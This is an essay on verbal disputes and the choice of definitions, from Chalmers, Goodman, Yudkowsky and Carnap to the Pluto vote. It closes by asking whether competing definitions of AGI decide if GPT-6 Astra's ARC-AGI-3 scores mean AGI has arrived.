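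Chalmers has no reliable way to identify bedrock concepts. He counts it as evidence if a concept keeps appearing in the analysis of others but is itself hard to analyze, or if a question like Moore's about goodness stays open however much else we know. He considers this evidence uncertain. His paper includes spatial and temporal concepts among the candidates, but his slides for a talk, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, give his view of them as "No".

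This uncertainty matters most in the deepest disagreements. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate and report, and the other facts about how its mind functions, no question about its consciousness remains. Chalmers thinks that one does. Both can predict that they would have nothing left to disagree about if "conscious" and its synonyms were banned. Dennett will take this to show that the rest of the argument was empty, and Chalmers will take it to show that the concept can't be defined in more basic terms, so the method can't decide between them. Requiring every real disagreement to be about something observable wouldn't help either. By that standard, the argument about the promise wouldn't be real either, even if one person was about to break it and the other was trying to stop them.

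Cohnitz thinks that Chalmers is too ready to treat philosophical disputes as more than verbal, because they usually involve fundamental terms. He develops Chalmers's example of a human and a Martian looking at two apples on a table. The human counts two objects, while the Martian counts three because Martians also treat the pair as an object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects", but still disagree about whether the third thing *really* exists. If the two species have different basic concepts of existence, Cohnitz argues, they are still talking past each other, and neither may be able to acquire the concept needed to see this. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, and reserves "merely verbal" for disputes that people can resolve by distinguishing two meanings.

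Chalmers can answer that his method leaves open whether this dispute is real. When the parties run out of other words for stating their disagreement, he says, they must find out in some other way whether it was verbal. He also thinks that people can share a bedrock concept while applying it very differently, so the Martian's different way of counting doesn't prove that it has another concept of existence. But this doesn't show that the parties share the concept, and Cohnitz accepts that his own tests can't rule this out. Elimination is most informative about words such as "sound" and "planet", which people can replace with plainer ones.

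### Verbal disputes that matter

A verbal dispute can still be important. Chalmers calls a dispute *merely* verbal when nothing that matters in the subject depends on how people use the word. In law something often does, as when the Nix family's import duty depended on the word "vegetables". A court deciding whether a killing was murder, or whether a couple's union is a marriage, can't settle the case by distinguishing murder₁ from murder₂, because the statute uses only one word and someone's liberty or pension depends on whether it applies. Promises work the same way. The council promised affordable flats, so people who agree about every rent still need to know what the promise meant before they can say whether the council has kept it.

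Chalmers's other examples are "torture" and "terrorism". Suppose an official says his interrogators don't torture prisoners, but he uses the word only for treatment that causes lasting injury. His critics use it for any deliberate infliction of severe pain. Both sides could agree about what happened in the cells, and subscripts would help them describe it. But the official's usage is also a persuasive definition, and if the public accepts it, many people will tolerate treatment they would otherwise have opposed. Chalmers says there may then be a serious practical question about what we ought to count as torture. Following Charles Peirce, he calls such questions the ethics of terminology.

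Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people often argue about what a word should mean without saying so. Philosophers had reasoned that if a missionary and a cannibal really disagree about what is good, they must mean the same thing by "good", since otherwise they would be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell reject that inference. In a metalinguistic negotiation, each speaker uses a word in their own sense to advocate that sense, and the speakers really disagree about which concept the word should express.

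One of their examples is an argument about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both sides may know everything relevant about the horse and about how people use the word. They keep arguing because calling someone an athlete is an honour, and they disagree about whether a horse should receive it. Someone who applied elimination hastily would ban the word "athlete", find no further disagreement about Secretariat, and dismiss the argument as pointless. Chalmers's procedure invites this mistake by setting aside disagreements about what a word should mean, although he also tells people to ask what depends on the answer. Secretariat's place on a list of great athletes might depend on whether he counts as one, whereas nothing depends on the answer in the squirrel's case.

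One weakness of Plunkett and Sundell's diagnosis is that the people arguing may reject it. Someone who thinks eating animals is wrong will usually say that the claim is about animals, not about the word "wrong". Plunkett and Sundell can reply that speakers don't always know what keeps their argument going. That is plausible for "athlete", but establishing it in a particular case requires finding out how the speakers would react to a proposal about usage. If the missionary and the cannibal agreed on separate words for their two senses of "good", they would still disagree about whether to eat people.

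W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are essentially contested. On his account, such a concept stands for a complex achievement that people value but whose parts they can reasonably rank differently. One person may think the most important part of democracy is that voters can remove a government, while another thinks it is that citizens take part in decisions themselves. Each knows that others dispute this use of the word and defends it against them. Gallie thought such disputes could be genuine even if they never ended, with respectable arguments on every side.

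He used two conditions to distinguish these concepts from merely confused ones. The rivals must accept the authority of a common exemplar, such as a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, which each claims to continue. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to develop what they all admire. The rivals would refuse to split "democracy" into democracy₁ and democracy₂ because each would be giving up a claim to the whole tradition. But rivals who accept the same exemplar can still disagree about what made it admirable, just as a tiger can be a sample of more than one kind.

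Chalmers could accept most of this and still object to classifying a concept instead of a particular dispute. Switzerland held frequent referendums in 1960, but women could not vote in national ones until 1971. Two people who agree on these facts may still argue over whether the country was a democracy in 1960. If both think the exclusion of women was a grave injustice, and nothing else depends on the label, they are arguing about a word. If one of them thinks the exclusion hardly mattered because the men voted so often, they disagree about how much women's votes matter, and could continue to disagree without using the word "democracy".

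## What makes one definition better than another?

Two people who find they were only arguing about a word may still have to choose a meaning for it. Their choice isn't true or false, so no experiment can refute it. Logicians can reject a definition that leads to a contradiction or lets them prove more than it should, but a definition can pass these tests and still be useless. One way to criticise such a definition is to ask what the word helps people predict.

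### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman wanted to know why some words support predictions and others don't. His example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (fourth edition, 1983), which contains lectures he gave in London in 1953, is the invented word "grue":

> An emerald is grue if and only if someone examines it before a certain time and finds it green, or nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

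Suppose it is the start of 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and by the definition each is also grue. People infer from the green emeralds that all emeralds are green. The same reasoning about the grue emeralds leads to the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which means that the ones first examined after 2050 will be blue. No emerald changes colour, because "grue" covers green stones first examined up to a date and blue ones first examined after it.

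The definition of "grue" is eliminable and conservative, and all the reports that past emeralds were grue are true. Goodman (1984) concluded that categories are neither true nor false, but that using the wrong one makes a prediction invalid.

Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that we should reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" applies to things that people examine before 2050 and find blue, and to green things that nobody examines before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date.

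Goodman thought the difference lay in our habits. People have long used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue" that way, so "green" is entrenched. He didn't think it mattered here why some categories had become entrenched and others hadn't. His account gives the right answer about emeralds, but it doesn't explain why predictions about green things keep succeeding. Goodman would have said that anyone who wants that explained is asking for a guarantee that nobody can have.

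### Clusters of properties

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky tries to describe what the world has to be like for a word to be useful. He pictures every object as a point in a space with one dimension for each property, such as mass, volume or colour. Robins, sparrows and pigeons lie close together, penguins and ostriches lie further out, and Abraham Lincoln is very far away. A cluster may have no property that all its members share and everything else lacks. "Feathered flying things" is still a good enough definition of birds, even though penguins don't fly, because it leads the listener to the right cluster. By that standard, "featherless biped" would have worked quite well for a stranger looking for human beings in Athens, at least until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken that also fit the definition.

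A cluster is useful because some of its traits can be predicted from others. In an invented example, a bay contains 600 fish and 400 dolphins. All the fish have gills and two-chambered hearts, and 582 of them lay eggs. The dolphins have lungs and four-chambered hearts, and none of them lays eggs. Anyone who sees that one of these animals has gills can predict that it has a two-chambered heart and probably lays eggs.

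Yudkowsky's *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008) introduces the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have green eyes, 500 have black hair and 50 have both, so black hair is just as common among green-eyed people as among everyone else. Suppose also that 300 townspeople like ketchup, including 15 of the 50 wiggins.

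| Question | Chance before looking | What one then learns | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this animal have a two-chambered heart? | 60% | It has gills | 100% |
| Does this animal lay eggs? | 58% | It has gills | 97% |
| Does this person have black hair? | 50% | The person has green eyes | 50% |
| Does this person like ketchup? | 30% | The person is a wiggin | 30% |

"Wiggin" has a clear definition and 50 real instances, but knowing that someone is a wiggin tells you only what the definition states. Yudkowsky even calls such a word a lie, because people who hear a new word assume it marks a group worth distinguishing.

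Information theory gives a measure of the difference. The entropy of a property, *H*, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out whether something has it. The mutual information of two properties is the number of questions that knowing one saves you when you want to know the other:

> I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

In the bay, the presence of gills has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and so does the number of heart chambers. Each determines the other, so the two together also have an entropy of only 0.97 bits, and their mutual information is 0.97 + 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.97 bits. For eyes and hair in the town, the mutual information is 0.47 + 1 − 1.47 = 0 bits.

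This explains why "fish" is more useful than "wiggin", but it doesn't solve Goodman's problem. Someone has to choose the dimensions of the space, and a person who used grueness as a dimension instead of greenness would find that all the emeralds examined so far cluster just as tightly. How to measure distance is also partly a choice. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how to do it, Yudkowsky replied that one can sometimes draw boundaries without measuring distance, and that statisticians often just rescale every dimension to have the same spread, which he called an ad hoc technique. A reader objected that this still leaves open whether the point (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is. It is closer in a straight line, at a distance of about 1.7 rather than 3, but if one adds up the differences along each dimension, both points are 3 away.

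### Whales

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a time traveller who tries to correct King Solomon. The traveller says that a whale is a *behemah*, the translator's word for "mammal", and not a *dag*, or fish. Solomon replies that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea. He doesn't care about a whale's genes or tiny hairs. He needs to know whether to put whale oil under his Ministry of Dag, which has ships on the coast, or his Ministry of Behemah, which has hunters on horseback.

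Solomon's category supports predictions. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a *dag* can expect it to have fins and a streamlined body, and to be easier to catch from a boat than from land. But they would be wrong to expect a whale to lay eggs because nearly all the other *dag* do. Knowing that a whale is a mammal would give them the right answer about eggs, and about lungs, milk and the heart. Whales group with the other *dag* if we compare animals by shape and habitat, and with the other mammals if we compare them by anatomy and reproduction. Which properties go together is a fact about animals, but the properties Solomon needs to predict depend on what he is doing.

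Alexander says that biologists chose descent as the tie-breaker for hard cases. But descent alone can't explain why whales don't count as fish, because a lungfish is more closely related to a whale than to a salmon. A category that included the first fish and all its descendants would include whales and people. The modern meaning of "fish" excludes a large branch of those descendants, whose members became very different from the rest. Facts about descent still limit what anyone can truthfully say. However "fish" is defined, herring and salmon are more closely related to each other than either is to whales.

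None of this settles how English speakers now use the word "fish". In The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré observes that almost all educated people are now confident that whales aren't fish. He thinks this is enough to make them right that whales are "now no longer fish", which implies that whales could have stopped being fish without the animals changing.

### The vote on Pluto

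In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted on a definition of "planet". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports, the definition has three conditions:

- The body orbits the Sun.
- It has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape.
- It has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition, and the other eight planets meet all three.

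Astronomers needed a definition because they were finding more bodies like Pluto. One of them, later named Eris, is about a quarter more massive than Pluto. No rule based on mass could include Pluto and exclude Eris, so keeping exactly nine planets would have meant making an exception for Pluto. An earlier draft of the definition, which relied mainly on roundness, would have raised the number to twelve by adding Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon, and more would probably have followed.

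The IAU didn't specify how clear a body's neighbourhood has to be to meet the third condition. The astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Each of the eight planets has at least thousands of times the mass of its neighbours, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours. The IAU chose to base its definition on a gap that already existed, and astronomers could set the threshold almost anywhere in that gap and get the same eight planets.

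Astronomers still had to decide whether a body's effect on its surroundings should matter. Some planetary scientists, including Alan Stern, who led the first mission to Pluto, prefer to classify bodies by their own properties. A round body is massive enough to have an interesting geology, and Pluto has mountains and frozen-nitrogen glaciers. Their definition groups together things that a geologist would study in similar ways, whereas the IAU's is more useful to someone studying how the solar system formed. Measuring Pluto more accurately won't show which purpose the word "planet" ought to serve.

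People expected a large, round body to have a regular orbit, no close rivals and a position fairly near the Sun. Pluto has only about half of these features, so Alexander thinks the ideal answer is to admit that the features don't always go together and leave it there. But the people who write textbooks and name new objects still need a shared rule.

### Borders and maps

Alexander compares choosing a category to drawing a border. A UN official dividing land between Israel and Palestine could make Palestine a perfect circle five miles in radius. That border would be stupid because it would achieve nothing anyone wants from a settlement, but it wouldn't be factually incorrect. People also make exceptions in real borders for things they value, as when Turkey kept a small plot of land inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks.

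Alexander uses this comparison to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with. Many people meet some of the typical criteria for being a man but not others. People tend to say that chromosomes decide the difficult cases, but he expects most of them would also call someone with XY chromosomes a woman if that person looked entirely female because their body didn't respond to male hormones. If the facts don't require a particular tie-breaker, people can consider the consequences when choosing one. Alexander had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to his hospital, and he thought saving someone's life justified a slightly odd boundary.

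Zack Davis, a programmer and blogger, published a reply in 2019 that didn't mention Alexander. He later explained, in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, that he had wanted to answer the philosophy without bringing in the politics. He also thought that claims such as "trans women are women" need empirical arguments and nobody can make them true by definition.

Davis accepts that sailors had good reason to group dolphins with fish, and that people with different interests may attend to different properties. But he argues that they can't choose which properties go together. He thinks people may let their values guide what they want to know about, but shouldn't let them change what they write down about it. For example, a political map can leave out mountains because its readers want to see countries. However, a mapmaker who leaves Everest off a map of mountains because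 his sister died there would mislead readers who use the map to find mountains.

His best example is a factory whose owner promotes a worker to "Vice President of Sorting" without changing the worker's duties, pay or boss. Suppose that a third of all jobs have high pay and a grand title, and the rest have low pay and a plain one. Job seekers can then infer the pay from the title, and the mutual information between the two is 0.92 bits. If employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid workers, the mutual information falls to 0.25 bits. The workers with new titles may be pleased, but job seekers can no longer tell much about pay from a title.

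The two are closer than they first appear. In December 2019 Alexander added a note saying that people should worry about how they define words, that bad definitions can confuse or deceive, and that the facts usually leave only a few plausible options. The remaining dispute is whether a benefit unrelated to prediction can justify a less informative word. Davis's calculation shows that the loss of information is real, but some losses are worth accepting. Whether this one is depends largely on whether the people who rely on the word know that its use has changed. The job seekers don't, so they will keep expecting good pay, much as the council's tenants expected affordable rents.

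For "man" and "woman", that means finding out what people infer from the words in a particular setting and how often each rule would mislead them. A doctor who needs to know whether a patient has a prostate may need a different word from someone making introductions at a party. Alexander himself welcomes separate terms for chromosomes, anatomy and gender. With separate terms, people could disagree about how to use "woman" without losing any of the information that Davis wants to preserve. They would still disagree about which meaning should belong to the ordinary word, and that disagreement may be a metalinguistic negotiation. (A popular comment on Davis's later essay, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), makes the more general point that other people will sometimes care about different regularities.)

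### Carnap's four criteria

Rudolf Carnap had drawn up a list of what to look for in 1950, when he described how to replace a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should have four features:

- **Similarity:** it should resemble the old concept, though it needn't match it exactly.
- **Exactness:** its rules of use should be precise.
- **Fruitfulness:** it should figure in many general statements, meaning laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic or mathematics.
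- **Simplicity:** it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with one that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life, because those animals have far more in common. They gave up some similarity to the old concept to get a more fruitful one. The predictive answer is therefore part of Carnap's, since a concept that picks out a cluster will appear in more laws than one that doesn't.

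The criteria are less definite than they look. For exactness, Carnap was sympathetic to a proposal by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who called one expression more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. But Carnap didn't explain how to count general statements, although anyone can produce endless trivial variations on a single law. He also didn't say how similar the new concept must be, or how to weigh similarity against fruitfulness. Quine replaced the similarity requirement by asking what purposes the troublesome expression had served and looking for another way to achieve them, as set theorists did when they defined the ordered pair.

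### Concepts with a social purpose

Carnap was thinking mainly of science, but people also use concepts to criticise and change society. In 2000 the American philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed what she later called ameliorative analysis. She asks what the point of having a concept is and which concept would serve it best, rather than what people mean by a word or what kind of thing they have been applying it to.

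She wanted to understand and fight injustice between the sexes. She proposed, roughly, that someone is a woman if people subordinate her, socially or economically for example, because they take her body as evidence that she has a female's role in reproduction. This definition picks out a group whose members suffer a common injustice, which she thought feminists needed to explain.

Critics object that, under Haslanger's definition, a queen whom nobody subordinates wouldn't be a woman. Haslanger accepts this, and describes a society without women, in her sense, as a feminist goal, though she makes clear that it would still include female people. Her position is consistent, but it makes her definition a poor guide to how people use the word. It also makes "women are subordinated" true by definition, so anyone who wants to know whether the female people of some country are subordinated must still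 investigate. Haslanger states her purpose openly, as Aberdein would require, but a campaigner who quoted her conclusions without the definition would mislead people.

Many philosophers now call this kind of work conceptual engineering. In the introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Herman Cappelen defines it as assessing concepts and other means of representing things, proposing improvements and trying to put them into practice. A concept may be defective because it leads people to reason badly, does moral or political harm, holds back a theory or has no coherent meaning. Someone who finds a defect can tolerate it, or can improve the concept, abandon it or replace it for certain purposes. David Plunkett, who wrote the introduction with Cappelen, prefers to discuss "conceptual ethics", the question of which concepts we ought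 to use. He points out that one can study this question without trying to change how anyone talks.

Putting an improved definition into practice may be the hardest part. Astronomers could redefine "planet" by vote because schools and publishers generally follow them, but nobody has that authority over "woman" or "freedom". If Putnam is right that a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, one philosopher's decision to use it differently won't change what it means in English.

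### Changing the subject

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to the procedure. He argued that philosophers' questions usually concern concepts from ordinary life, and that to lay down rules for a more exact scientific concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Suppose someone asks whether we have free will, and a philosopher replaces "free" with "not acting under threat". The philosopher can now show that many acts are free, but the questioner may have been worried about something else.

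Strawson also argued that to show the new concept helps with the old problem, a philosopher has to explain how the two concepts are related. That seems to require an exact grasp of the old concept, and someone who already has that doesn't need a replacement.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but worse than a special tool for some, such as cutting thin slices for a microscope. He had also said that the work should begin with an informal explanation of the old concept, using examples and synonyms. That largely meets Strawson's second difficulty, because we can know a concept well enough to see where it falls short without having a complete theory of it.

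Later philosophers have answered the first objection by arguing that a concept can change its extension and remain about the same thing. On one version of this argument, the subject hasn't changed if the new concept serves the same function as the old one. This works well for the ordered pair, whose function mathematicians can state in a line, but less well for free will, where people disagree about what the function is. A concept's function can also change while people go on discussing the same thing. Ancient Greek astronomers used their word for planets to pick out lights that wander across the sky, including the Sun and the Moon. Copernicus needed the concept for a different purpose when he argued that the Earth is a planet, yet it would be odd to say that he had changed the subject.

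Cappelen prefers to appeal to the topic. He argues that topics are broader than exact meanings, so two people can talk about the same topic even if they draw its boundaries differently. A pupil who said in 2005 that Neptune is a planet and one who said it in 2007 had slightly different rules for the word "planet", but we would naturally report that they said the same thing. This explains why a small change needn't matter, but it doesn't by itself establish how large a change can be before the topic is lost, which defenders of an ambitious redefinition will need to know.

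Strawson's objection is strongest when the new concept leaves out what the questioner cared about. Someone may wonder whether anyone deserves to be punished, given that causes before our birth may have settled what we do. Learning that most criminals weren't acting under threat doesn't answer that question. By contrast, a child who asks how many planets there are loses nothing by accepting the answer "eight", as long as the teacher adds that the number fell because of a vote and that Pluto still exists.

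## Does the definition of intelligence decide whether AGI has arrived?

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing declined to look for the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a machine could do well at a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which, while the machine tries to pass for the person.

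Turing did not define thinking as success in the imitation game, since he allowed that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. But he considered the question of whether machines can think too vague to be worth discussing, and predicted that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That is a prediction about how people use the word, and it could come true without anyone discovering anything about machines.

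In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the game with five-minute conversations. When they instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. This answers Turing's substitute question, at least for short conversations, but it hasn't ended the argument about whether machines think. Some people wanted to know whether machines are conscious and others whether a machine could be trusted with a job, and they can learn little about either from five minutes of chat.

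### A formula for intelligence

Most of the current argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI with broad ability at roughly a human level. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of general ability that didn't depend on imitating people. After collecting about seventy definitions of intelligence, they proposed in 2007 that it is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

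> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ.
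- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the score. A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on the language it is written in.

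Suppose that only two environments matter, a maze whose shortest program is 3 bits long and a card game whose shortest program is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B has the reverse. A scores 0.9/2³ + 0.1/2¹⁰, or about 0.113, while B scores about 0.013. On a different reference machine, the card game might need 3 bits and the maze 10. B would then score about 0.113 and A about 0.013, although neither agent has changed.

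Switching machines can change the length of any program by only a limited number of bits, enough to hold a translator from one machine's code to the other's. That hardly matters when compressing a large file, but in the formula a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, one can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum, and another that puts it close to the minimum. One of their constructions uses a machine on which very short programs describe worlds that stop giving rewards once an agent departs from a favoured policy, so an agent that does nothing can be rated almost perfectly intelligent if doing nothing is the favoured policy.

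Goodman's "grue" raised the same problem, since whether "green" or "grue" is simpler to define depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Nobody would pick such a perverse machine, but the judgement that it is perverse comes from outside the formula. Even two ordinary machines could rank two similar agents differently.

### What the rival definitions measure

Definitions of AGI usually avoid the reference machine by comparing systems with people, but they compare different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A team at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in which one axis grades performance, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. The team graded autonomy on a separate scale.

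Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors (2025) based their definition of AGI on a psychological theory of human abilities. They required a system to match a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, and weighted the areas equally. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had argued in 2019 that no such list of accomplishments measures intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for.

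These definitions can classify the same system differently even when nobody disputes what it can do. A program might do the work of accountants, translators and most other workers better than they do, without supervision, but rely on other software to store anything it needs to remember. It could satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail Hendrycks's test. Another program might learn any new skill as quickly as a person but not yet have learned a trade. Chollet would rate it highly, but the charter would exclude it until someone trained it.

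Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that how many things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, while early language models did many things badly. Many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that is both general and far better than humans. The researchers who popularised the term would have called such a system superintelligence.

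### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asked what each type of definition implied about the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. His evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
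| Results on tasks | AGI, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers across many jobs |
| DeepMind's levels | "Emerging", one level below what most people had meant by AGI |
| Hendrycks's ten abilities | Not AGI, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Not AGI, because the best 2025 competition entry solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles that people find easy |
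| No agreed measure | No yes-or-no answer |

The claim gets much of its force from the phrase "a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and his co-authors use the same phrase, but they require a system to match that adult across all ten areas. Someone who lists a dozen tasks on which a chatbot beats graduates has shown that it meets a much weaker standard, but can sound as if they had shown that it meets the ten-area one.

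Aguilera Briones also rated the definitions on five criteria: whether they supply a usable test, require breadth, specify whether a system must act on its own, specify whom to compare it with, and keep the same meaning over time. Even the best, Hendrycks's and Chollet's, got only three high ratings and two partial ones each, while defining AGI by results on tasks got one partial rating and four low ones. He rated them only on how well they would let independent judges reach a public verdict. A forecaster might care more about whether a definition follows a measurable trend, and a regulator might prefer one that gives an early warning, even if it sometimes gives a false alarm.

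Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned the ratings himself. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other judges would agree with him, and that regrouping the definitions himself, which did not change the main result, was no substitute for an independent test. The choice of claim also matters. Because it mentions only "many" tasks, it was likely to succeed under the definition that counts tasks and fail under those that require more. A claim that a particular system had replaced most office workers would have produced a different table.

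He concludes that more evidence about what systems can do won't settle the dispute until people agree on a definition. That is right about the dispute as a whole, but some verdicts in the table also depend on evidence. The answer under Chollet's criterion was "no" because of a test score, and within a year scores on a harder test had risen sharply.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

The harder test is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a person takes by the number the system takes and squaring the result, with a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where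 a person takes 10 therefore gets 1 per cent for that level. People solved every game, and every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

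| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a huge improvement.

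Whether Astra solved ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether its memory features count as part of Astra. People who know both scores can disagree about this even if they agree about what happened in the games. ARC Prize uses one score to compare models under the same conditions and the other to show what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. It plans to publish both in future.

The foundation had good reason to keep custom harnesses off its official leaderboard in March, because people can build their own understanding of a game into the software. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with the help of a hand-built harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game with the same approach. This concern applies much less to OpenAI's adapter, which handles memory in a general way and, according to TNW, uses documented features available to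 any developer. Even so, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median human player who finished the level. That median is easier to beat than the baseline in the rules published in March, the second-best of ten players. OpenAI's launch announcement quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt describing the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

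ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of closed games with fixed rules covers only some of those skills. It therefore said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

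### The argument without the word "AGI"

Brockman and his critics accept the same scores. If they gave up the word "AGI", as Chalmers's method of elimination requires, some of their disagreement would disappear, but several questions would remain:

- Does Astra's skill at closed games carry over to open-ended work? Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects "loads of problems" there and better results on tasks whose answers a computer can check.
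- How reliable is its ability to build a model of an unfamiliar situation? Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, considers this the key question. He welcomes the ability itself, which he has argued for years that AI needs.
- Can it come up with ideas that its users couldn't? Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.
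- How much human supervision does it need to do a whole job?

Researchers can investigate all of these, and the answers don't depend on what anyone means by "AGI". The answers also may not agree. At its launch, Astra scored 61 on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. (The firm released a new version of the index the next day.) Someone who calls ARC-AGI-3 a better measure of intelligence than that index has to explain what else ARC-AGI-3 scores predict.

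Some disagreements about whether AGI has arrived may be mostly about what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. AGI pioneer Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while reading far less than they have, whereas today's models are trained on the whole internet. Both can accept that language models are unusually broad and need vast amounts of text. They would disagree about more than the term if Bach predicted that such models will fail at some task because of how they learn, and Agüera y Arcas denied it.

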